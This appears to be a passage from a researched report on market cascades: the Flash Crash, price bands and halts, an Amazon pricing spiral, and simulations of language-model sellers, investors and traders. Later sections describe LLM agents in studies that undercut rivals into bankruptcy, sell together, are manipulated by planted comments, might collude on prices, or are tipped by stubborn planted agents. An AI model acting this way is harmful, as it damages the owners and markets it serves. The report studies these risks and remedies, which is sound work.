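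This loop alone probably doesn't account for the crash, which also depended on the supply of buy orders. Suppose that buy orders for 500 contracts wait at each price step of a quarter of an index point, and that no new ones arrive. Selling 990 contracts in a minute lowers the price by about two steps. If orders for only 50 contracts wait at each step, selling 1,960 in a minute lowers the price by about 39 steps, or nearly 1% of the index. The program sells twice as fast in the second case, but the price falls about twenty times as fast, mostly because there are fewer buy orders.

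The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or some 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 in the six or seven minutes afterwards, or roughly 6,000 a minute. It sold more than twice as fast while prices were rising, so the speed of its selling alone cannot have determined which way the market went.

### Fast traders who did nothing unusual

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with an identifier for each account. They picked out the accounts, from more than 15,000, that bought and sold throughout the day and kept their holdings small. They classified the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, almost 200 on a typical day, as market makers.

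They compared the change in each group's holdings with the change in price, second by second. On the three ordinary days, the fast traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, while market makers did the opposite. The fast traders' pattern did not change significantly when prices collapsed on 6 May, but the market makers' pattern did, which suggests that the test was sensitive enough to detect a change.

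As a group, the fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never more than 1,500. At its average pace before the pause, the selling program could have sold that combined total in about two minutes. The two groups did not have the capacity to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts, and they had no obligation to try.

These results fit the view that fast traders did not start the crash, but they may have made it worse. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell sharply, whereas the market makers held on to theirs until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues make no claim about cause from their second-by-second comparison of holdings and prices, because each affects the other. Their data contain only completed trades, so they cannot show who withdrew buy orders.

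A fast trader that always brings its holdings back towards zero resembles a locally stable car. But it can do so only by passing its contracts to someone else, and on Thursday 6 May most of the likely takers were trying to do the same. A trading rule that had worked well from Monday to Wednesday could therefore do harm on Thursday without changing, because there were hardly any buyers.

### Broken links between markets

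Menkveld and Yueshen, in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*, look for the missing buyers in other markets. The E-mini and SPY follow the same index, and American shares trade on a dozen exchanges. When someone sells heavily in one market, arbitrageurs buy there and sell in the others, which spreads the selling across buyers in all of them. When arbitrage stops, the seller has to rely on buyers in that one market.

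Yueshen summarises their findings in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Prices for the same shares began to differ between exchanges before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to fall. At the worst moment, a trader could in principle have made more than $500 per contract by buying E-mini futures and selling SPY at a price over 1% higher, but too few traders did this to close the gap.

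The mutual fund company sold most of its contracts after the links had failed. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the sale. On this account, the crash harmed the seller, even if the seller may also have helped cause it.

The explanation fills a gap in the regulators' account, since they described arbitrageurs absorbing the sale at first but didn't fully explain why the arbitrageurs stopped. But the broken link could also be a symptom of the crash rather than a cause. Arbitrageurs who feared wild prices or unreliable data would have withdrawn for the same reasons as everyone else, perhaps a little sooner. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence suggestive, and Yueshen says the true cause of the crash is still unknown.

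### The exchange's defence of the seller

The day after the regulators' report appeared, CME Group, which runs the E-mini market, objected to the report's emphasis on the fund's sale. CME Group (2010) pointed out that the sale was a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. The program split the sale into small orders, and other traders could not have known its total size. The fund sold more than half of the contracts while prices were rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, it accounted for less than 5% of all sales.

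The last figure is the hardest to reconcile with the loop. A program that keeps to 9% of the previous minute's volume would fall below 5% of present volume only if volume rose by more than 80% a minute. Either volume rose that fast during those minutes or the program fell behind its target. It may well have fallen behind, because it used limit orders, which set a minimum price and can go unfilled when the market drops below it. Nanex, a firm that sells market data, argued that the fund never sent orders that would trade at once against existing buy orders. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had the fund's trading records, found that half its orders were limit orders and half were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available.

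The program may still have contributed to the crash, even though it made only a small share of the final sales. By then it had been selling for about ten minutes, and the traders who would normally have absorbed a shock were trying to sell what they had bought. Kirilenko and colleagues find that long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought in the minutes before the crash. That is far more than the fast traders and market makers could hold, and about as many as the program sold.

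CME Group also had an interest in showing that the fault lay elsewhere. Five years later, CME Group (2015) repeated that futures had not caused the crash and said that the regulators agreed. Yet the regulators' report begins its account of the crash with the fund's sale of futures.

The program was well-behaved in the narrow sense that it did what its users asked, which was to sell without regard to price or time. As with the cruise controllers, the weakness was an omission by the designers. A specification that slowed the sale when the price fell quickly would probably have saved the fund a great deal of money.

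### The trader who broke the rules

In April 2015, police in London arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who had traded E-mini futures on the day of the crash. He later pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. His law firm, Dechert (2020), describes spoofing as placing orders to move prices with no intention of trading. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply can place large sell orders, wait for other traders to lower their prices, and cancel the orders before anyone accepts them.

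Sarao originally faced 22 criminal charges. After helping the authorities identify other cheats, he received a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The newspaper says only that his trades may have contributed to the crash.

His guilt means that not everyone in the market was well-behaved. Other traders may also have been breaking the rules. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* reports that prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing, including some from high-frequency trading firms. These charges do not show that those firms were spoofing on 6 May.

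Sarao's orders are much less likely to explain the size of the crash. The authorities said he had used the same technique on many other days, and the market did not collapse on those days. On 6 May, his false sell orders may have discouraged buyers in the hours before the fall, leaving the market weaker when the fund began to sell. But the crash also depended on how thousands of other traders responded, and nearly all of them were trading lawfully.

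So the crash is a less clear case than the road tests, in which every car worked as its manufacturer intended. At least one participant in the crash was dishonest, and there are several plausible causes. Researchers can replay the records, but they can't rerun the afternoon with the fund or Sarao removed.

### Less like a line of cars than it seems

In the E-mini market, the disturbance travelled in a loop rather than in a fixed order, as it would along a line of cars. The program's sales raised the trading volume to which it was responding, and fast traders bought from and sold to the same small group.

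The market also became more sensitive to orders as the disturbance grew, whereas in the linear model of cruise control a car brakes in the same proportion wherever it is in line. By 2:45 p.m. on 6 May, more than 99% of the waiting buy orders had gone, so an order that would hardly have moved the price in the morning could move it a long way. Testing the selling program or a fast trader on a normal day would have revealed little wrong with either.

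The chain is a better comparison for what happened between markets. Selling passed from futures to SPY and then to individual shares, and the disturbance was far larger by the time it reached them. The E-mini fell by roughly 5% in the worst few minutes, while some shares briefly lost almost all their value. But those shares fell so far because their buyers had also withdrawn, and most other shares fell much less.

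### Price bands and trading halts

The five-second pause came immediately before the recovery, and CME Group credits it with giving buyers time to return. One event can't prove that, but the explanation is plausible. The fund's program kept selling heavily after the pause and the price still rose, so buyers must have returned.

A rule of this kind, which halts activity when a measured quantity moves too far or too fast, is called a circuit breaker. The American stock market had one for the whole market in 2010, but its lowest trigger was a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell by about 9%. Individual shares had no common protection. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved trial circuit breakers for single shares in June 2010, and on 31 May 2012 it approved price bands to replace them. The bands began to take effect in April 2013, and the SEC approved them permanently in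 2019.

A price band is the range of prices within which exchanges may trade a share. During most of the day, the band for a large company's share is 5% either side of its average price over the past five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can buy or sell the share below $95 or above $105. The band moves with the average, so a share can still fall a long way over an hour, but it cannot suddenly fall to a penny.

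If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to the bottom of the band, the share enters a "limit state". Often a buyer steps in and trading continues. If the limit state lasts 15 seconds, the share's main exchange must halt trading, normally for five minutes, then reopen it with an auction. The band therefore stops isolated errors without a halt, and the halt lets the price fall further when investors really think the share is worth less.

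The SEC also lowered the triggers for halting the whole market. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

### The halts of 24 August 2015

When the American market opened on Monday 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy had already pushed prices down around the world. Many of the worst falls were in exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. SPY is one such fund. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other.

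InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities the funds owned did not begin trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened on the morning of August 24, because of safeguards against a catastrophic sell-off. If a fund was selling for 20% less than the shares it held had been worth on Friday, traders often could not tell whether that was a bargain, because nearly half of those shares had no current price. Even a trader who felt sure it was a bargain could not sell the untraded shares to lock in the profit.

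Fund prices dropped steeply, hit their bands and set off halts. While a fund was halted, anyone who meant to buy it or use it as a hedge had to wait or trade something else. There were 1,278 halts that day. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all of them to 327 exchange-traded products, which probably overstates the number of halts in those products. According to an estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*, such products had more than a thousand halts, or about 85% of the total. If both the estimate and the number of products are right, each affected product was halted about three times on average. Reopening a fund did little good while traders still couldn't tell what it was worth.

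The SEC's study, as The Trade reports, found that the opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse. Delayed openings in New York can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that owns only Nasdaq-listed shares was also extremely volatile that morning. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Still, the day showed that a safeguard can add to a disturbance. Halting one disorderly share makes sense when the others are trading normally, but halting hundreds of linked shares and funds at different times cuts the connections that would bring their prices back into line. Menkveld and Yueshen suspect that a similar loss of connections happened by accident in 2010.

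One response was to coordinate how exchanges reopen trading after a halt. Under a change the SEC approved in 2017, no exchange may resume trading in a halted share until the share's main exchange has reopened it, even if that takes longer than planned.

### The rules in 2026

The exchanges that operate the price bands see no need to recalibrate them for daytime trading, according to the limit up, limit down (LULD) Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report*. The largest recent change is the move to overnight trading. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that major American exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for the evening of 6 December 2026, mainly to serve investors overseas.

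Few people trade at night, so buy orders are thin and a modest sale can move a price a long way. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands for trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. The bands are based on the official closing price and the last price before 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a share closes at $100 and its last price before 7:45 p.m. is $110, it can trade between $80 and $132 overnight. The limits are wider for very cheap shares and for funds that borrow to magnify their returns.

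Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight bands do not move during the session, and reaching one does not automatically halt trading. A share's main exchange can still order a halt, which lasts for the rest of the night. This makes a repeat of the 2015 cycle of halts and reopenings unlikely. But a share could also fall by 19% in seconds without an automatic pause like the one that preceded the recovery in 2010. The exchanges plan to study overnight trading before they propose permanent rules.

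## Markets of AI sellers and AI investors

Price bands limit how far a share can fall on an American exchange. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' programs drove up the price of a textbook on flies, with no similar limit to stop them. Language-model agents can now set prices and manage savings. In simulations, they have bankrupted one another and sold investments at the same time.

A seller or investor counts as well-behaved here if it pursues its owner's interests in the way the owner intended.

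### The price of a book about flies

The biologist Michael Eisen learned of the book when a member of his laboratory tried to buy a copy. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Heer, 2011) quotes his account that used copies started at $35.54, while the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen kept watching the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook. According to Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*, profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268.

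| Round | profnath's price | bordeebook's price |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |
| 5 | $5,680,525 | $7,217,612 |
| 10 | $18,651,736 | $23,698,690 |

The calculated price after ten rounds is within $50 of the actual peak, $23,698,655.93. (Chiodo and Müller give profnath's ratio as 0.9963, which would make the tenth price almost half a million dollars too low.)

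Each program did what its owner wanted, but neither factored in whether anyone would buy the book. Because bordeebook added 27% to profnath's price, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% to bring prices down. Competition from other sellers might have lowered prices, but the book was out of print, as The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) notes.

The spiral ended on 18 April, when someone at profnath noticed and cut the price to $106.23. Bordeebook's program then automatically lowered its price to $134.97, according to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*. If both programs had continued as before, the price would have returned to its peak after 51 rounds. Black Gate points out that the programs had no sanity check. A maximum price in either one would have stopped the spiral.

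### Five AI firms competing for customers

Competition between language-model agents can also push prices too low. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five firms sell the same product for 365 simulated days, and one language model runs all five. Each firm starts with $500 and pays $1 per unit of stock, $2 a day in overheads, and a daily tax of 5% of its cash. Every morning it sets a price and decides how much stock to buy. About 30 customers come each day, and each compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest. A firm whose cash falls below zero leaves the market permanently.

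Karten and colleagues ran each arrangement three times, so every bankruptcy rate describes 15 firms. When customers compared three firms, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Bankruptcy rate | Firms bankrupt, out of 15 | Average final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 13 | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 10 | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 0 | $1.94 |

The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost. The last remaining firm then raised its price to more than three times its cost, so customers benefited only briefly. The Sonnet firms settled at a price that kept them all in business, though with thin margins.

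Bankruptcies became more common when customers could compare more firms. If each customer visits one firm at random, every firm gets a fifth of the customers at any price, so undercutting wins no extra customers. If customers compare three of the five firms, the cheapest gets 60% of them, the next 30%, the third 10% and the two most expensive none. If they compare all five, the cheapest gets every customer. A firm without sales runs out of money in about seven weeks, so each firm has a strong reason to match any price cut immediately.

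Karten and colleagues then told some of the firms to act as price anchors, which meant keeping prices above cost, including overheads, and not matching competitors' price cuts. When each customer visited only one firm, having three anchors among the five firms kept bankruptcy rates at or below 0.20 for all three models. When customers compared three firms, the rates with three anchors stayed above 0.80 for Gemini and GPT. GPT's rate was higher than with no anchors, although with a sample of 15 firms the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's rate fell to 0.07 only when all five firms were anchors.

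When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms still went bankrupt even if every firm was an anchor. Selling below cost may not be the cause in this case, because a firm that holds its price at $2.00 sells nothing if another holds its price at $1.99.

Training worked better than instructions. Karten and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning in 32-day practice markets. They began with all five firms acting as anchors, which held their prices, and reduced the number of anchors as survival improved. During training, overall survival rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Survival among firms that were not anchors rose from zero to 68%, because the trained firms no longer joined in the undercutting.

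The practice markets, however, were much shorter than the main test. Under the published rules, a firm that did nothing for 32 days would still have $65 left, so the untrained firms must have lost their money through their own trading. The other firms in training also ran on a fixed copy of the original model, whereas a competitor that learned to exploit a firm with a predictable price might do better against it.

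A price of $2 is better for customers than $3.42, but it is still twice the cost of the product, and a competition authority might ask why all the firms hold it. The study's overall score rises with survival and profit and does not directly measure what customers pay. In other experiments, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high together, so a remedy for undercutting could encourage that behavior.

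### Whether selling below cost is good behaviour

Karten and colleagues describe the price cuts as rational for the individual firm and destructive for the market. This is convincing when the price stays above the unit cost, since the firm gains customers and still earns something on each sale. But a firm with an equal share of customers, about six a day, must charge at least $1.33 to cover its overheads, so prices could become ruinous before any firm sold a unit for less than it had paid.

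Selling below cost is harder to defend, because it makes sense only if the firm expects to outlast its rivals and recover the money by charging more later. Only two of the 15 Gemini firms survived across three markets, so at least one market lost all its firms. Those are poor odds for a firm that could have stayed in business by charging about $2, as Sonnet's firms did.

Part of the problem was therefore that the Gemini firms were bad at business, like the language-model agents that ordered too much in the Beer Game. Karten and colleagues did not test human sellers or simple pricing rules in the same market. That comparison would have shown how much of the collapse came from the models and how much came from market rules that let the cheapest firm take every sale.

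### Investors deciding whether to leave a fund

Investors in a fund can harm one another by leaving. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper of the European Central Bank, study a fund with 50 investors, of whom 30 must choose between taking out $1 now and staying. To pay out $1 the fund has to sell assets worth $1.25, because it sells in a hurry. If W investors leave, each one who stays receives:

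2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

θ is the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. If θ is 0.6 and nobody leaves, staying pays $1.20. If 20 others leave, it pays $1, and if all 29 others leave, it pays about $0.79. So each departure gives the rest more reason to leave. Whatever the others do, everyone should leave if θ is below 0.5 and stay if it is above about 0.76. In between, the best choice depends on what the others choose.

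Anand and colleagues tested two kinds of AI investor. The first learns by trial and error, using Q-learning. Each investor keeps an estimate of what staying pays and updates it after every round in which it stays:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

In the basic game these investors coordinated well, all leaving when θ was below about 0.56 and all staying when it was above. The researchers then added default risk, so that the fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise. This left the average payoff unchanged, so the investors should have behaved as before, but they now left when θ was below about 0.85.

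The update rule explains why. At θ = 0.8, if nobody leaves, staying pays $2 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, an average of $1.60. Five defaults in a row are enough to lower an investor's estimate from this correct value to $0.94, below the certain $1 from leaving. Five in a row is unlikely in any particular stretch, but training lasts 500,000 rounds. Once the estimate is below $1, the investor leaves except when it tries staying at random. It does this less and less often as training goes on, so it has fewer chances to learn that staying usually pays. Its departures also lower the payoff for investors who stay.

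Anand and colleagues call each of their agents individually aligned with its own objective. That is generous, since the same arithmetic would mislead a learner alone in the fund. Testing a single agent with default risk could therefore reveal much of the problem. The result also depends on design choices. The excessive withdrawals largely disappeared when a default cost investors a quarter of their money instead of all of it. Slower learning delayed the withdrawals.

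The other investors were 30 copies of the language model DeepSeek-R1. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated the average payoff instead of learning it from experience. But when the best choice depended on what the others did, copies with identical instructions disagreed. Some stayed because they expected everyone else to stay, while others assumed the worst case and left. Both lines of reasoning were sound, but the fund could not predict how many investors would leave.

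Coordination improved when each copy received a slightly different, imprecise estimate of θ instead of the true value. Each then reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold, and withdrawals closely followed the theory. But the theoretical threshold is about 0.57, so investors still leave in some cases where all of them would gain by staying.

Disagreement among the copies may even protect a fund, since losing half its investors does less damage than losing all of them. But each language-model investor decided only once, without seeing what the others had done, so the experiment cannot show whether withdrawals would accelerate. In Fu and colleagues' simulated bank run, most episodes did end in failure.

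### When AI investors steady a market

People often trade by following the crowd, and AI investors might do so less. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their own information and made more rational decisions than people had, which could mean fewer price bubbles. However, explicitly guiding the models to maximise profit could make them herd. Following other traders can be profitable because their trades reveal what they know, and investors would naturally ask an agent to maximise profit.

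Ross and colleagues, who found that leading models' trading errors are correlated, also tested models in a simulated market for one stock. Its true value rose from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. The other traders bought and sold at random. Replacing more of these random traders with language-model agents kept the price closer to the true value for all three models. The agents that placed the largest orders in response to a given pricing error corrected it best.

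Large orders are helpful only up to a point. In this market, the price moves each round by δ times the average order, where δ is larger in a thin market. If agents order λ shares for every dollar of error, then:

next error = (1 − δλ) × present error

The error shrinks as long as δλ is between 0 and 2, although the price overshoots when δλ is above 1. Above 2, the swings grow. Agents that steady a market with many buyers and sellers could therefore destabilise one with few, without changing how they trade.

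The agents also depended on accurate information. They saw an estimate of the share's true value, and in a second experiment Ross and colleagues added eight comments every round claiming that this estimate was 25–30% too high. The agents acted on the comments and sold when they should have bought. When all the traders were language-model agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all of them traded at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, though all three had always done so when the comments were neutral.

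The comments all told agents to trade on the lower value, so this is an extreme case. But the steadying result is just as artificial, because it comes from a market where agents are told the right price. Real investors have to estimate that price from news, and many of them read the same news.

### Shared risk rules and market-wide selling

AI investors can also share the automatic rules that protect their clients from losses. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, argues that these rules matter more for market-wide selling than shared AI models do. Kohli, an independent researcher, simulates apps in which an AI agent manages each client's savings. Every trading day has four steps:

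1. Each agent forms a view of 20 large American shares. Part of the view is common to all AI models, part comes from the company that provides the model, and part is specific to the client.
2. Some clients talk to their agents, which then update the portfolios they are aiming for. About 10% of clients do so on a quiet day, 25% after a typical market move and 55% after a move three times as large.
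3. An automatic risk check runs for every client. Half of the agents reduce shareholdings when prices become too volatile. Three in ten halve them once a client's portfolio has lost 15% from its peak.
4. The agents trade at once. Their combined orders move prices, which feed into the next day's risk checks.

For example, a client who normally keeps 60% of her savings in shares has a volatility limit of 12% a year. If measured volatility rises to 16%, her agent cuts her shares by a quarter, to 45% of her savings. This is prudent and well-behaved by ordinary standards, but every agent measures volatility in the same way, so many of them sell on the same day.

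Kohli assumes that prices respond to the square root of the orders the market has not yet absorbed:

price change = daily volatility × √(unabsorbed orders ÷ normal daily volume)

If share prices typically move by 1.2% a day and the agents' unabsorbed sales equal a quarter of a day's trading volume, the price falls by 0.6%. Four times as many unabsorbed sales would only double the fall. The market absorbs 5% of the remaining sales each day.

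Kohli based many of the settings on real data. Stock prices come from 8,312 trading days between 1990 and 2022. Kohli gives the largest AI provider 80.5% of users, matching its share of chatbot use in September 2026. The correlation between different providers' models, 0.48, comes from Ross and colleagues. Nobody yet knows how much of the market such agents will manage, so Kohli tries values from 1% to 15%.

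The main measure is the size of the fall that agents cause over five days, taken at the level that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. It is 0.6% when agents manage 1% of the market, 1.4% when they manage 5% and 2.2% when they manage 15%. These falls are 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by older automated advisers, which hold the same views but review each client once a month, with different clients on different days. Overall volatility barely changes, so a regulator who monitored only volatility would miss the larger falls.

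The clients' combined views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, and even an unlimited number of equal providers would raise that to only 3.5 investors. Yet switching to ten equal providers had no effect on extreme selling. An agent that dislikes one stock usually buys another, so common opinions mostly move money between stocks. For the whole market to fall, agents must reduce their total stockholdings together, and the risk rules make them do that.

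| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | no measurable change |
| More personalised advice | +6% |
| Large random variation added to agents' views | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' combined trading | −35% |
| Different risk limits for different clients | −52% |
| Last three together | −63% |

The limit on combined trading is a participation breaker, which caps agents' orders at 10% of a day's normal volume once they exceed 20%. Used alone, it takes effect on about 15% of days, but on fewer than 1% when the other two remedies also spread out the selling. The three remedies together had no measurable cost to clients, although the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a cost.

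Which remedy works better depends on the rule the agents follow. When all agents limited volatility, varying the limits reduced extreme selling by 65%, while slower trading reduced it by only 19%. When all agents sold after large losses, slower trading reduced extreme selling by 34%, and varying the rules made no clear difference.

Kohli also replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 crash, these shares fell by about 40%, and adding the agents deepened the fall by a further 8.6 percentage points. The three remedies reduced this extra fall to 2.5 points. In the 2008 replay, however, the agents made prices fall slightly less, because they sold early and started buying again before prices reached the bottom.

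### How far Kohli's result depends on the model

In these simulations, synchronisation causes most of the damage and feedback causes very little. Even when Kohli made conditions favourable to a spiral of selling, with every agent following risk rules and prices moving in proportion to sales, the estimated gain around the feedback loop was only 0.06. A gain of that size adds about 6% to a fall in prices.

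The gain stays low partly because other investors are always willing to buy. Kohli represents them only through the price formula, so they can't panic or step in to buy shares that have become cheap. In one variation, buyers withdrew more sharply when markets became volatile, and one of three simulated economies collapsed, though none did with the remedies in place. The Flash Crash suggests that the assumption that buyers will stay is important.

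The three remedies cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. But these were all variations on the same simulation, in which the agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. Kohli matched the similarity of the agents' views to measurements of real language models, but real models might also sell together for reasons the simulation leaves out.

The finding that more providers do not help is the least secure, because it follows from the assumption that shared opinions are mainly about which shares to prefer. When Kohli gave every agent the same false pessimism about the whole market for five days, prices fell by about 1.2%, however many providers there were. When the error affected only one provider's model, prices fell by about 1.1% if that provider served 80% of clients, but by 0.2% if it served 10%. So having more providers protects against one of them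 failing, even if it does nothing about risk rules they all share.

### What central banks are doing

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central bankers' forum on 30 June that trading firms still use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She warned that this could change quickly, and that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could make a stressed market more volatile. She suggested exploring whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch for faulty AI models.

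Breeden also said that existing rules were not designed with autonomous agents in mind, and that it was unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She announced no new rules in the speech, but Seers (2026) wrote for Reuters that it might mark a change of approach by the Bank, which had said for years that its existing framework was enough.

Members of Parliament accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Breeden (2026) rejected this in April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, telling them that the Bank was running simulations. *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (Reuters, 2026) reports that these tests would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off.

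The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulated market in which language-model agents manage portfolios. BIS announced the project in *Project Logos* (2026). The researchers plan to compare these agents with simpler rule-based ones, look for the causes of correlated behaviour and test ways to change it, according to an outline also titled *Project Logos*.

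In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, also warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). In its assessment that month, the committee considered what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

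Regulators who want a circuit breaker for AI agents will have to decide what should trigger it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tests one that responds to prices. In its simulated market, hundreds of language-model agents react to the same headline. When 200 agents consulted a live model, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, and with 400 it crashed in all five runs. The study then added price bands like those on American exchanges. The headline triggered no trading pauses in 300 runs, perhaps because the bands moved down with the price.

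When a crash began for some other reason, pauses did occur, about twice per run, but 400 agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Changes to the trading software itself, including hard limits on what agents could do, removed the extra fall. It takes more agents to cause a crash in a market with more buyers and sellers, or if agents split up their sales. Even 1,500 agents would be about 1% of the AI trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026, though they would all have to trade the same share using the same model.

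Kohli's breaker responds to the agents' combined orders, so it can act before prices have fallen far. No single firm knows that total, and firms cannot share their clients' trades. Kohli proposes that they combine their figures so that a regulator sees only the sum, with random noise added to protect individual clients. In simulations with a million clients, the breaker worked as well as with exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise set it off on an extra 23% of days, which restricted a lot of ordinary trading.

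## Groups of language-model agents that copy one another

AI investors mostly affect one another through prices. Agents that work together read each other's opinions, claims and code, and often copy them. Copying can spread a good answer, but it can also turn one agent's mistake, or an option that took the lead by chance, into the whole group's position.

An agent counts as well-behaved here if it gives a sensible answer, or follows its instructions, when it works alone.

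Amplification means that an error or a lead grows because agents respond to one another. A group can also reach a wrong answer without amplification. For example, fifty copies of a model that share a mistaken belief will agree on it even if they never communicate. To distinguish amplification from a shared error, researchers need to know what the same agents do when they cannot see each other.

### When a majority outweighs an agent's own view

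*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* covers nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from open versus closed borders to cats versus dogs. In the main experiments, 50 copies of one model each hold one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, the program picks an agent at random, shows it a list of the other agents' opinions and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent sees no arguments, facts or record of its own earlier answers.

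Let m be the number of agents who support A minus the number who support B, divided by the total. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. The chance that an agent chooses A closely follows this formula:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. β is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own bias towards A, expressed as the size of the majority that would influence an agent equally. An h of 0.2 has the same effect as a 60–40 majority for A.

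With β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 69% of the time. If all the others support B, it chooses A only 4% of the time. The group comes to rest where the next agent's choice is, on average, the same as the present balance:

m = tanh(β(m + h))

In this example, a group can settle with 99% of agents supporting A, or with 94% supporting B, even though every agent leans towards A. The group moves towards B if support for B is above a tipping point of about 72%, and towards A if it is below.

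The view that agents disfavour can persist only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough:

|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

The limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met this condition for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. For groups that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly separated those that stayed there from those that recovered.

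When agents have no leaning of their own, β is the gain near an even split. With β = 2, a 52–48 majority makes the next agent choose the majority view about 54% of the time, so conformity amplifies the imbalance, which tends to double. By contrast, if a group starts with 95% on one side and stays there, conformity has prevented it from recovering but has not amplified the imbalance.

The view a group settles on therefore depends heavily on how many agents start with each one. When Gemma agents began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently moved to self-identification. When 70% began with biological sex classification, some groups settled on each view, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it. Gemma's preference for renewable energy over fossil fuels, though, was so strong that its groups returned to it whatever the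 starting split.

An outsider can push a group past its tipping point by adding stubborn agents that never change their view. In theory, about 20 of them can tip a group of 50 in the example with β = 2 and h = 0.2. The group stays tipped after they leave because each remaining agent still sees a majority for B. In an experiment with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents permanently changed the group's view on the gender question, while 225 had no lasting effect on the energy question.

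"Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the view it would reach from an even split, including on trivial choices such as pizza or pasta. The task also favours conformity, since the other agents' opinions are the only information in the prompt. Several of the models ran with reasoning off or at a minimum. Rewording the prompt did not change the shape of the curve, but it changed β and h enough to move some pairs across the limit.

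### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues (PNAS, August 2026) rewarded agents for agreeing. In each meeting, two agents choose between two words, such as "her" and "his", without seeing each other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate large groups with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word given each of the 1,365 possible memories, then used those probabilities to draw the agents' choices.

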